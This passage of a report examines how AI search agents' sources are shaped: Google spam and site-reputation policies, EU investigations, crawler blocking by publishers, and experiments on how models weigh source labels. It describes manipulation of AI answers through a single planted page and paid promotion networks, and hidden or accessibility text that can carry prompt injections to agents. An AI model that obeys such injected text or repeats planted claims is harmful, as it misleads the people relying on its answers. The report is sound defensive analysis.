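Regulatory pressure may still discourage developers from using ratings. A developer that lowers a politically connected site in its agent's sources because of a NewsGuard score could attract regulators' attention, while one that ignores ratings faces no comparable pressure. JTI's approach is easier to defend because whether an outlet names its owner is a matter of fact, but it helps less when the owner is known and the stories are false. A developer could also combine several raters so that no single company's judgement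 decides what an agent reads, although raters that rely on one another's work would repeat the same mistakes.

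## Google's spam rules and removal from search indexes

A low rating for a site protects an agent's users only if the agent's developer uses the rating. When a search company ranks the site lower or removes it from its index, the change affects every agent that searches that index.

### Which AI products share an index

Google's index supplies AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results), AI Mode (a chat version of search) and the Gemini app. AI Mode alone has more than a billion monthly users, according to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*. Google also lets outside developers connect Gemini models to its search results, so its decisions about a page affect some agents that other companies built.

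Microsoft uses Bing's index for Copilot and sells access to the index. Other companies disclose less. When OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT in 2024, it said the feature used outside search providers and material from partner publishers. OpenAI also runs its own crawler. Anthropic added Brave Search, which has an independent index, to its list of subcontractors in March 2025, around the time it gave Claude web search. Perplexity crawls the web itself. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how many answers depend on each index, so they can't calculate how many agents a Google penalty affects.

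An EU order could eventually spread searches over more indexes. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, Google must give rival search engines and AI chatbots daily records of what people search for, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Access lasts five years at cost-based prices. The records would help rivals improve their search engines, but each engine would then need its own defences against spam.

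### Mass-produced pages and hidden text

In March 2024, Google announced a rule against mass-produced pages, along with rules on expired domains and third-party content (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The first rule bans "scaled content abuse", which Google defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether people or AI wrote them. Its examples include copying feeds and translating them automatically, and creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. The Pravda network's methods fit this description closely.

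Google's rule on mass-produced content depends on a page's purpose and its value to users, not on whether its claims are true. A carefully written false article about a war doesn't break this rule if it is published once on one site. A separate rule covers scams, such as false information about a business.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. A reviewer can impose a manual action, a penalty on particular pages or a whole site. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google notifies the site's owner of a manual action, and the owner can fix the problem and request reconsideration. Google also updates its automated systems from time to time. It released three spam updates between March and August 2026, and the third introduced no new kinds of violation, according to Rijo's *Google drops EEA search penalties under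 site reputation policy August 30* (2026).

On 15 May 2026 Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate its AI answers. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change applied existing rules to those answers and created no new ones. The change removes a possible excuse for companies that write pages to influence AI summaries. The policy covers only Google Search, so other companies' chatbots benefit only when they use Google's results.

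Google's older ban on hidden text also applies to some attacks on agents, because it covers white-on-white text, which can conceal a prompt injection. Google allows text that only screen readers can reach if it is there to help people who use them. Some agents read pages through the same accessibility data, so an attacker could put an instruction there, and Google would have to distinguish it from an honest image description. In its Bing guidelines, Microsoft explicitly names prompt injection and warns that offenders may be demoted or removed.

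The other rule prohibits cloaking, but Google's definition covers only differences between what search engines and users see. If a seller sends a biased page only to AI agents that open it directly, Google's crawler won't detect it.

### Third-party pages on reputable sites

Google generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. Suppose a weedkiller maker pays a newspaper to host a comparison that ranks its product first. The comparison could appear high in the results because of the newspaper's journalism, and an agent researching weedkillers might then cite it.

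Google's site reputation abuse policy targets what the search industry calls parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). As announced in Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), the policy covered very low-value third-party content that a site hosted for ranking purposes and did not closely oversee. Google began enforcing it that May. In November, *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) widened the rule so that a publisher's oversight no longer excused the content.

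The current version applies when a site hosts third-party content mainly because of the site's existing ranking signals. Oversight is again a factor, though no single factor is decisive. Reviewers consider whether the third-party section looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is similar, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

Google's examples suggest that it is unlikely to act against a newspaper's coupon section made with a commercial partner if the newspaper links to it from its main pages, discloses the arrangement and takes editorial responsibility. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils in a business publication if the article copies a marketplace's text and readers can't reach it from the publication's menus. By these standards, the herbicide comparison could pass if the newspaper edited it properly and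 labelled it as advertising. The comparison might still be biased, and an agent that receives only a short passage might not see the label.

A manual action affects only the offending part of the site. The publisher can move the pages to a new domain with no reputation, which Google considers far less likely to cause a problem. Moving them to another established site may repeat the violation. If a site keeps trying to evade the rules, Google may remove more of its sections from search or exclude it from features such as Top Stories.

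### Evidence on whether spam fell

Google reported in April 2024 that its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. It didn't publish data that would let others check the figure.

Independent evidence is patchier. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. High-ranking pages tended to be more heavily optimised and to carry more affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales. Google's updates during the year noticeably reduced spam, but mostly for a short time. This suggests that later improvements may not last either, but the study ended before the 2024 rules and can't measure their effect.

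Observers did see manual actions remove particular pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a German search specialist, Christian Kunz, found that news sites' coupon pages had vanished from the top results for a search for Zalando discount codes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) cites a search consultant in Italy who reported that such pages had gone from the results she checked, except those on the news agency Ansa's site. These checks covered only a few searches in a heavily commercial part of the web. They confirm that Google can clear a type of page from its top results, but they don't show whether the replacements were any better.

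### One false page about hot dogs

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether one page could change what chatbots tell people. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website and ranked himself first. He claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event he had invented. The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

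Within 24 hours, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his text almost word for word when asked about hot-dog-eating tech journalists. ChatGPT repeated the claim too. Claude didn't, although it may only have been slower to find the page.

Hardly anyone had searched for the topic before, and no honest page competed with Germain's, so the test is an extreme case of a data void. It doesn't show that one page could change the answer to a popular question such as which weedkiller to buy. But Germain also found commercial examples. AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts relied on press releases from the companies they recommended.

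The answers changed after Germain published his story. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first listed well-known tech journalists as hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it linked to Germain's page and later coverage, and described the claim as misleading or humorous.

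ChatGPT could evidently still find the page, so news coverage may have corrected its answer by supplying information that had been missing. Google's answer could have changed for the same reason, or because Google acted against the page. An ordinary seller who tries the trick won't publish an exposé afterwards, and it's possible that nobody else will either.

Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers that May and described the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Germain's page fits that definition because he wrote it to manipulate AI answers. But it was one page on his own site, with none of the copying or borrowed reputation that Google's more specific rules describe, so an automated system would have had little to detect except the lie.

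### Paid promotion at scale

Companies now sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI search tools retrieve and cite it. Some of the techniques are harmless in themselves. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier research which found that quotations, statistics and an authoritative tone affected whether a source appeared in AI answers.

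*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of a paid network. It studies one operation that publishes promotional articles for clients on three large Chinese platforms where anyone can post. The study linked 1,985 accounts to the operation and inferred 466,357 promotional placements, about 235 per account.

The researchers then examined nine AI search engines from the United States and China. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 20% came from the network under a loose test of whether a page belonged to it. Under a strict test the share was 4.5%, which is still large for a single operation.

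On eight of the engines, 52% of answers named the network's clients, compared with 68% for the leading companies in the same categories. Tang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the placements work. The two percentages alone don't prove this, because some clients may have been well known before they paid for promotion. Comparing the same clients before and after a campaign would be a stronger test.

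Google's site reputation policy doesn't cover sites designed for user posts, such as forums. A separate rule prohibits spam in those posts, but it is hard to enforce because removing a whole platform from the index would also remove its honest posts, and each promotional article may look acceptable on its own. Tang and colleagues conclude that defenders need to look at the accounts behind the articles and at patterns across a platform. The platform is in the best position to do this because it can see when accounts register and post together, while a search company sees mainly the finished pages.

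Agents rely a good deal on user posts for at least some questions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* summarises research by Mochizuki and colleagues in which such posts supplied around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions.

A search company could instead try to detect the optimisation itself. *GEO-Flag* (2026) proposes a detector for pages optimised for AI search, and applies it to pages from Google Search and Gemini's search-based answers. But careful publishers also add statistics and quotations, so a search company would need some further sign of deception before demoting a page.

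### The European Commission's investigation

Publishers argued that Google's site reputation policy punished an ordinary way of funding journalism. Many news organisations earn money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and a manual action could remove this content from search almost overnight. The Current reported that the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025 and that other publishers' groups raised similar concerns.

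On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). The case concerned Articles 6(5) and 6(12), according to GRC Report's *EU Opens DMA Investigation into Google Over Demotion of News Publishers*. These articles require Google to rank sites on fair and non-discriminatory terms and to give businesses fair access to its search engine. A violation can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

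Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit", and argued that the policy protects users from deceptive pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported in May that Google had nevertheless offered the Commission changes to the policy.

On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying these manual actions to searches in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. It announced the change two days earlier in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). It also lifted past penalties in the EEA and let eligible sites take disputes to mediation.

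In the EEA, Google may now treat the disputed section as separate from the rest of the site. It then stops presuming that the section's pages are as good as the newspaper's other pages, and over time ranks the section on its own merits. The newspaper's casino reviews, for example, would compete with other casino reviews without the help of the newspaper's reputation. Rijo points out that this loss could eventually push a weak page down about as far as a penalty would. But Google says separation isn't automatic, and the section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals immediately.

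Google can now rank the same page differently for searchers in Berlin and Boston. Agents may run on servers far from their users, so if Google determines location by where the search comes from, a German user's agent could receive American results.

A Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), although Google still has the policy and still applies penalties elsewhere. Google, by contrast, argues that users in the EEA lose a protection against spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). A researcher could gather evidence on Google's claim by running the same searches inside and outside the EEA and comparing the pages that AI answers cite.

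The Commission said in August that it would monitor how Google applied the new rules. Its 12-month target for finishing the investigation passed in November 2026, and it doesn't appear to have announced a formal decision closing the case.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A disguised advertisement on a newspaper's site can mislead an agent because the newspaper is trustworthy. But Google dominates search and competes with publishers for advertising, so publishers need reasons and a way to appeal when it demotes pages that earn them money. Separation seems a sensible compromise, provided Google applies it quickly enough to matter.

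### Removal under EU sanctions

Search companies also remove sites because governments order them to. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the broadcasting of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban, Regulation 2022/350, also prohibits operators from enabling or facilitating these broadcasts. It lists cable, satellite and internet providers among its examples but doesn't mention search engines.

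The Commission told Google that the ban covered search engines, so Google had to remove the outlets from search results in the EU. The Commission also said that social networks had to delete users' posts that reproduced the outlets' content. The message became public through Lumen, a database of removal requests.

A search company can carry out such an order without judging individual articles, because the law names the publishers. Mirror sites, which copy a banned site's material to another address, make the order much less effective. The company has to find each new address and connect it to the banned outlet, while the operator can register another in minutes. The Pravda network's copies get around the ban in a similar way. Delisting also doesn't stop an agent from opening a banned site directly.

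RT France challenged the ban at the EU's General Court, arguing that it violated freedom of expression. The court rejected the challenge in July 2022, finding that the ban restricted expression but was proportionate, partly because it was temporary and left RT's staff free to do other work, such as research and interviews. The European Federation of Journalists had objected that censorship was the wrong way to fight disinformation.

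The objection is stronger for search. Broadcasting puts propaganda in front of a passive audience, whereas a person who searches for RT may be a journalist checking what it said. If that journalist asks an agent about RT's coverage of a battle, the agent may have to rely on other people's accounts of it. The agent should at least tell the user that the original source is missing because of a legal ban. The legal basis for search removal is also weaker than it looks, because it depended on how the Commission read a general word, "facilitate". A government with less respect for the press could use a similarly broad law against independent outlets.

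### Reputation scores for domains

A domain reputation score would let a search company or agent treat a site according to its record without banning it. Google already does something similar with new pages, which it presumes to be better or worse depending on the quality of the site's other pages. The herbicide comparison on the newspaper's site shows one weakness of this approach.

New sites are a harder problem. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study communities where people can easily change their names. If newcomers start with full trust, cheats can misbehave and return under a new name. Distrusting newcomers discourages this but also penalizes honest ones. Search companies face the same choice because web domains are cheap. A high starting score helps an operator that keeps registering new domains, while a low one can keep a new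 local newspaper out of AI answers even when no one else has covered the story.

An attacker can buy a domain whose owner has let the registration lapse. The domain often keeps the ranking value of links from other sites, as Practical Ecommerce explains. Google prohibits buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value. Its examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site and medical products on a former charity's. A buyer who publishes plausible articles on a related subject would be much harder to catch.

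Simple scores can make old domains especially attractive. Suppose a search company scored each domain with this invented formula:

score = (pages found honest + 1) ÷ (all pages checked + 2)

A new site with three honest pages would score 4/5, or 0.80. An old domain with 998 honest pages would score 999/1,000, or 0.999. If a manipulator bought the old domain and added 50 deceptive pages, its score would fall only to 999/1,050, or about 0.95, even if the search company caught every one. The old domain would still rank above the new site until the new site had 19 honest pages.

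Giving recent pages more weight would reduce this advantage. A search company could also reset a domain's score when its owner changes, but registration records often don't identify the owner. A newspaper sold legitimately would also lose the reputation its reporters had built.

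## News publishers that block AI crawlers

Many news publishers are trying to block AI companies from their pages, which often have the information needed to correct a false claim. If careful newsrooms block AI crawlers and propaganda sites don't, agents may end up with worse sources, even though search companies try to keep deceptive pages out of AI answers.

### What robots.txt controls

These two lines in a site's robots.txt file ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site:

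```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In a robots.txt rule, the first line names the crawler and the second gives the paths it should avoid. A single slash means every page. Site owners have used the format since 1994. The rule is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it or give a false name. To enforce it, a publisher has to set its server or content delivery network to refuse the crawler's requests, which researchers call active blocking.

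AI companies collect pages for several purposes, and publishers have to make a separate decision about each. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, distinguishes four:

| Purpose | How a publisher can refuse | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Disallow GPTBot in robots.txt | Works only if the crawler obeys |
| Building a search index | Disallow OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt | Works only if the crawler obeys, and may cost the publisher visitors |
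| Writing AI answers from an existing search index | Change a setting in Google's tool for site owners | Covers only Google |
| Opening a page at a user's request | Make the server refuse ChatGPT-User | A robots.txt rule is rarely enough, because most programs of this kind ignore it |

Google also lets site owners disallow Google-Extended, a name that controls how Google uses pages it has already crawled. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which describes a set of factual test questions, this covers both training Gemini and grounding in the Gemini app, where retrieved pages are used to support an answer. It doesn't cover AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of Google's results, so a publisher that disallows Google-Extended may still appear there.

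### Reputable and misinformation sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) provides the main evidence that reputable news sites are closing to AI crawlers while misinformation sites stay open. It examines the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules about 63 AI crawlers and similar programs. The sites came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates the accuracy of news outlets. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one of these programs from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 of the programs on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

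Archived robots.txt files show that 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites nearly disappears for active blocking of ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. When the researchers requested each site's home page under that name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. Under another name associated with Anthropic, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names, only one also disallowed both in robots.txt. Some of the refusals may come from a hosting company's security settings, which reject unfamiliar bots. Most misinformation sites have never written a rule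 about AI crawlers, so it would be wrong to conclude that they deliberately try to attract them.

The 60% figure also includes sites that refuse only a single minor crawler. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings involve human judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't observe what real crawlers did or what ended up in any training set.

The effect on a crawl could still be large. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed the crawler of Common Crawl, the public archive in which DFRLab later found Pravda pages. If the crawler obeyed, the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable sites it could crawl would rise by about 87%. That calculation counts sites, not pages, and developers can filter the archive before training.

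More recent surveys of different samples also find widespread blocking. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 64% of newspapers restrict AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, while only 8% use dedicated anti-bot software. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in how well sites defend themselves. The marketing company BuzzStream found that 75% of the biggest news sites in the United States and Britain disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, 62% disallowed GPTBot and 46% disallowed Google-Extended, according to Search Engine Journal. Press Gazette, using the same data, lists Fox News, The Independent and Politico among the 14% of the top 50 that allowed all 11 AI crawlers in the analysis.

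About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse every bot they haven't approved. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, adopted this policy in May 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

### Does blocking leave agents with worse sources?

Suppose the newspaper that covered the flood blocks all AI crawlers, and a user asks an agent whether the high street is open. The agent might find the article in a search index but get an error when it tries to open it. It might then rely on another site's rewritten copy, which is unsigned and contains a mistake. How often this happens depends on how crawlers behave, who has a licence and what search indexes still supply.

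Not all crawlers follow robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 self-declared bots in their university's web logs over 40 days while changing the robots.txt rules. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI crawlers that claimed to respect robots.txt generally did. Blocking is therefore more likely to keep an article out of training data than to stop an agent from reading it.

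Another widely repeated figure is weaker evidence that crawlers disobey robots.txt than it seems. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that the analytics firm ScalePost found robots.txt files made up only 0.15% of roughly a billion requests from four AI companies' crawlers in 30 days. That is still about 1.5 million requests. Spread evenly over about 50 publisher sites, they would amount to around 1,000 checks per site per day, which is plenty. The figure also doesn't show whether the crawlers followed the rules in the files.

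Some publishers have had so much trouble with AI crawlers that they now actively block them. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how Bay City News, a local newsroom, did this. Deck reports that People Inc., a magazine publisher, went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000 when it began refusing them by default. If more publishers do the same, agents will lose access to pages they can now read only because their crawlers ignore robots.txt.

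Because of licensing deals, a publisher may admit one company's agents and block another's. Dow Jones admits three OpenAI bots because its parent, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found the same pattern at *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, which allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. A small AI developer that can't afford such deals has more reason to worry about its sources than OpenAI does.

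Search indexes matter most, because they supply many agents. Until 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only by giving up traffic from ordinary search. The UK's competition regulator ordered Google to change this, and on 31 August 2026 Google gave every site a setting that removes it from AI answers without affecting its search ranking. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, found that after a week AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers. By mid-November there was still no sign of a wider exit, even among publishers and news sites.

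Liu has to infer from citations which sites have left, since only a site's owner can see the setting, and eleven weeks is a short time. The result still seriously weakens the simple version of the worry. Most of these sites evidently object more to training, which sends them few or no readers, than to being cited, and their pages are still available to Google's AI Overviews.

### What studies of answers have found

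Sites that block Google's AI crawler appear somewhat less often in Google's AI answers. Before the new setting, according to Liu, when sites ranked in the top ten, AI Overviews cited those that disallow Google-Extended 40% of the time and those that block no AI crawlers 47% of the time. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini's answers on 11,500 queries in December 2025. They also found that AI Overviews were less likely to use sites that block Google's AI crawler, although Google still had access to those pages.

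Neither comparison proves that blocking caused the difference. News sites block more than most sites, and AI Overviews may favour other kinds of pages for reasons unrelated to blocking. Grossman and colleagues found, for example, that AI answers drew less on popular, government and educational sites than ordinary search did, and more on sites that Google owns. They also found that AI answers to sensitive queries relied on less credible sources, though blocking may be only a small part of the reason.

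*SimpleQA Verified* gives a hint of how much information AI agents would lose if crawlers obeyed every publisher's opt-out. At one stage of building a test from 2,664 factual questions, many of them niche, it removed the 30.4% whose reference pages came from publishers using AI opt-outs. Other sites may also have the answers, but there may be very few for obscure questions. Chatbots cited the Pravda network most often when few sites covered a topic, so blocking is likely to do the most harm on topics that only one or two careful outlets cover.

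Early evidence on training is more reassuring. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out, and found that developers could respect these opt-outs and still train capable models. But the models were small enough to train on a university budget, and general ability isn't the same as resistance to propaganda.

None of these studies compares an agent's errors on the same questions with and without access to the publishers that block crawlers. GDI hid 191 unreliable sites from Claude and found no clear benefit. Hiding reputable sites instead would directly test whether blocking leads to more errors. The questions should cover narrow local topics as well as major news.

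### The publishers' case

Publishers have good reasons to block AI crawlers. Liu cites two randomised experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. Chatbots send even fewer readers. People followed a link to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of *The Telegraph* told BuzzStream that publishers block because "there's almost no value exchange".

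Bots also use servers that publishers pay for. Deck reports figures from the analytics company Known Agents showing that bots accounted for around 34% of pageviews over 90 days across more than 5,000 randomly selected sites, and that about 29% of those bots were AI-related. If AI-related bots viewed as many pages each as other bots, they would account for about one pageview in ten. The cost is harder to estimate because a page of text costs much less to deliver than a video.

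Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but FT Strategies, a consultancy that analysed the files of 70 large publishers, points out that the file is also a public record of a publisher's position, which could help in licensing negotiations or regulatory proceedings. Publishers that leave their sites open to crawlers have less to sell in a licensing deal.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), however, found that large publishers lost traffic when they blocked AI bots. Liu cites research by Lin in which news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. A publisher can therefore refuse training with little loss of traffic while staying available to agents that search.

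### Letting AI in on agreed terms

Making that choice is still harder than it should be. IPTC currently recommends thirteen separate techniques for opting out of data mining (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*). In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to agree on a common way to state preferences. The group aimed to finish that September, but IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the group's final call for comments drew an unexpected response.

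The group's August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson), defines two uses, training and search. A publisher could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training and allow search. But the draft's definition of search excludes summaries, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads a page and writes an answer. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group's members are still arguing about a category for such uses. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Cloudflare, whose network delivers pages for many websites, already offers one in its own robots.txt line, which states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training.

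On 30 October 2026 four large companies backed a simpler proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. A publisher would add one group of lines under the name `__usage_ai-training` instead of listing every company's crawler. Anthropic has begun to support it, OpenAI promises to do so within months, and Google promises to in 2027. Meta hasn't committed to supporting it. The IETF hasn't approved the proposal. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called it "window dressing", noting that the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl.

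The same lines will have different effects at different companies. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google they will also stop Gemini from using the site for grounding. A newspaper that wants only to refuse training could therefore disappear from Gemini's answers. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft will let publishers refuse training and grounding separately while staying in Bing's results. Microsoft's approach is better for agents, because a publisher can protect its archive from training without hiding today's news from them.

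All these signals let publishers refuse crawlers, but none provides a way to charge for access. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, lets a publisher link from robots.txt to a machine-readable licence. The licence can allow free use, require credit, or set a price for each crawl or each use in an answer. Cloudflare began testing payment per crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required". The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. RSL relies on AI companies to honour its terms, while Cloudflare can block crawlers it recognises if they don't pay.

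None of these systems rewards signed or attested content. The IETF draft records what a publisher permits but not who the publisher is, and it warns that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A publisher could charge more for signed articles under RSL, but an AI company has little reason to pay extra unless its agents check the signatures. Private licensing deals are a more promising starting point. A company that pays for a newspaper's work already has to distinguish the original from copies, and it could pay for signing as part of the deal.

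## Experiments on whether AI systems use information about sources

Signed articles, ratings, publisher lists and Content Credentials help an agent only if it reads these signals and weighs them well. An agent can ignore them and treat every page alike, or trust them too easily and believe any page that claims to come from a university.

Researchers can test whether a source label affects a model's answer by changing the label and keeping the text the same. Testing whether the model weighs the label well is harder, because someone has to decide how much the answer should change and how the model should respond when the label is false.

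### The same text under different names

Early work studied the text of sources more than who published them. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a disputed yes-or-no question with one paragraph on each side, and recorded which side the answer took. They also asked the models directly whether a paragraph was persuasive. The replies had little relation to which paragraphs changed the answers, so asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to learn which ones influence it.

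In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how a claim's publisher affects models' answers. They made 7,440 pairs of records about fictional people, buildings and organisations, so that no model could know the facts from training. The records in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each record to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how far this shifted the probability of each answer. Of the 13 open models they tested, 11 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Government agencies generally came first and newspapers second.

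Repetition easily overturned this order. When the social media user's record appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models switched to it, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When a single record named two users in its heading, the shift was only about 6 points. Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than adding a person who vouched for it, which gives an advantage to anyone who publishes in bulk. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, so the results may not apply to agents that do.

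*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models using the names of real sources. The models chose between news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and did similar tasks with research papers and products. Some of their preferences were sensible. They picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. Other preferences were hard to justify, such as some models' tendency to favour outlets with fewer followers.

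A model may also fail to recognize a source under a different name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that forgers could exploit this by choosing names that resemble trusted ones. Instructions to disregard the source had little effect.

### Changing a reliability score

A developer that licenses ratings could attach a score to each page instead of relying on what the model associates with a source's name. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested this on 1,584 claims in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave each model a claim and several pieces of evidence, most with a label of high or low trust. The model returned a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to decide), its confidence, and whether it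 needed to search further. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence text.

The models clearly responded to the labels. Confidence and requests for more evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. In one version of Qwen3, an open model, confidence fell by 7.3 percentage points when the labels dropped from high to low, and requests for further searches rose by 6.7 points.

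Swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and 16% to 50% of those from Veri-R1, a model trained for fact-checking. Su and colleagues count every change as a mistake because the evidence was the same. That is too strict for most of the changes, which were to or from "not enough information". For example, an agent that finds only poorly rated pages about a medicine may be right to withhold a verdict.

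Reversals between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to defend. They made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test. One claim was that mourners at the civil rights leader John Lewis's funeral didn't practise social distancing. A model's verdict on the evidence changed from "supports" to "refutes" after the label on a Facebook post rose from low to high. The second verdict was correct, but the model gave both with 95% confidence.

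Ordinary training can make this worse. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give correct verdicts, without rewarding it for following labels, and the share of verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15%. Every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false, so the model may have learned to use the label as a shortcut. Training on both versions of each claim, with the same correct verdict, reduced the problem in four of six tests of a 4-billion-parameter model but had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

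In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. In one version, the sentence came from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

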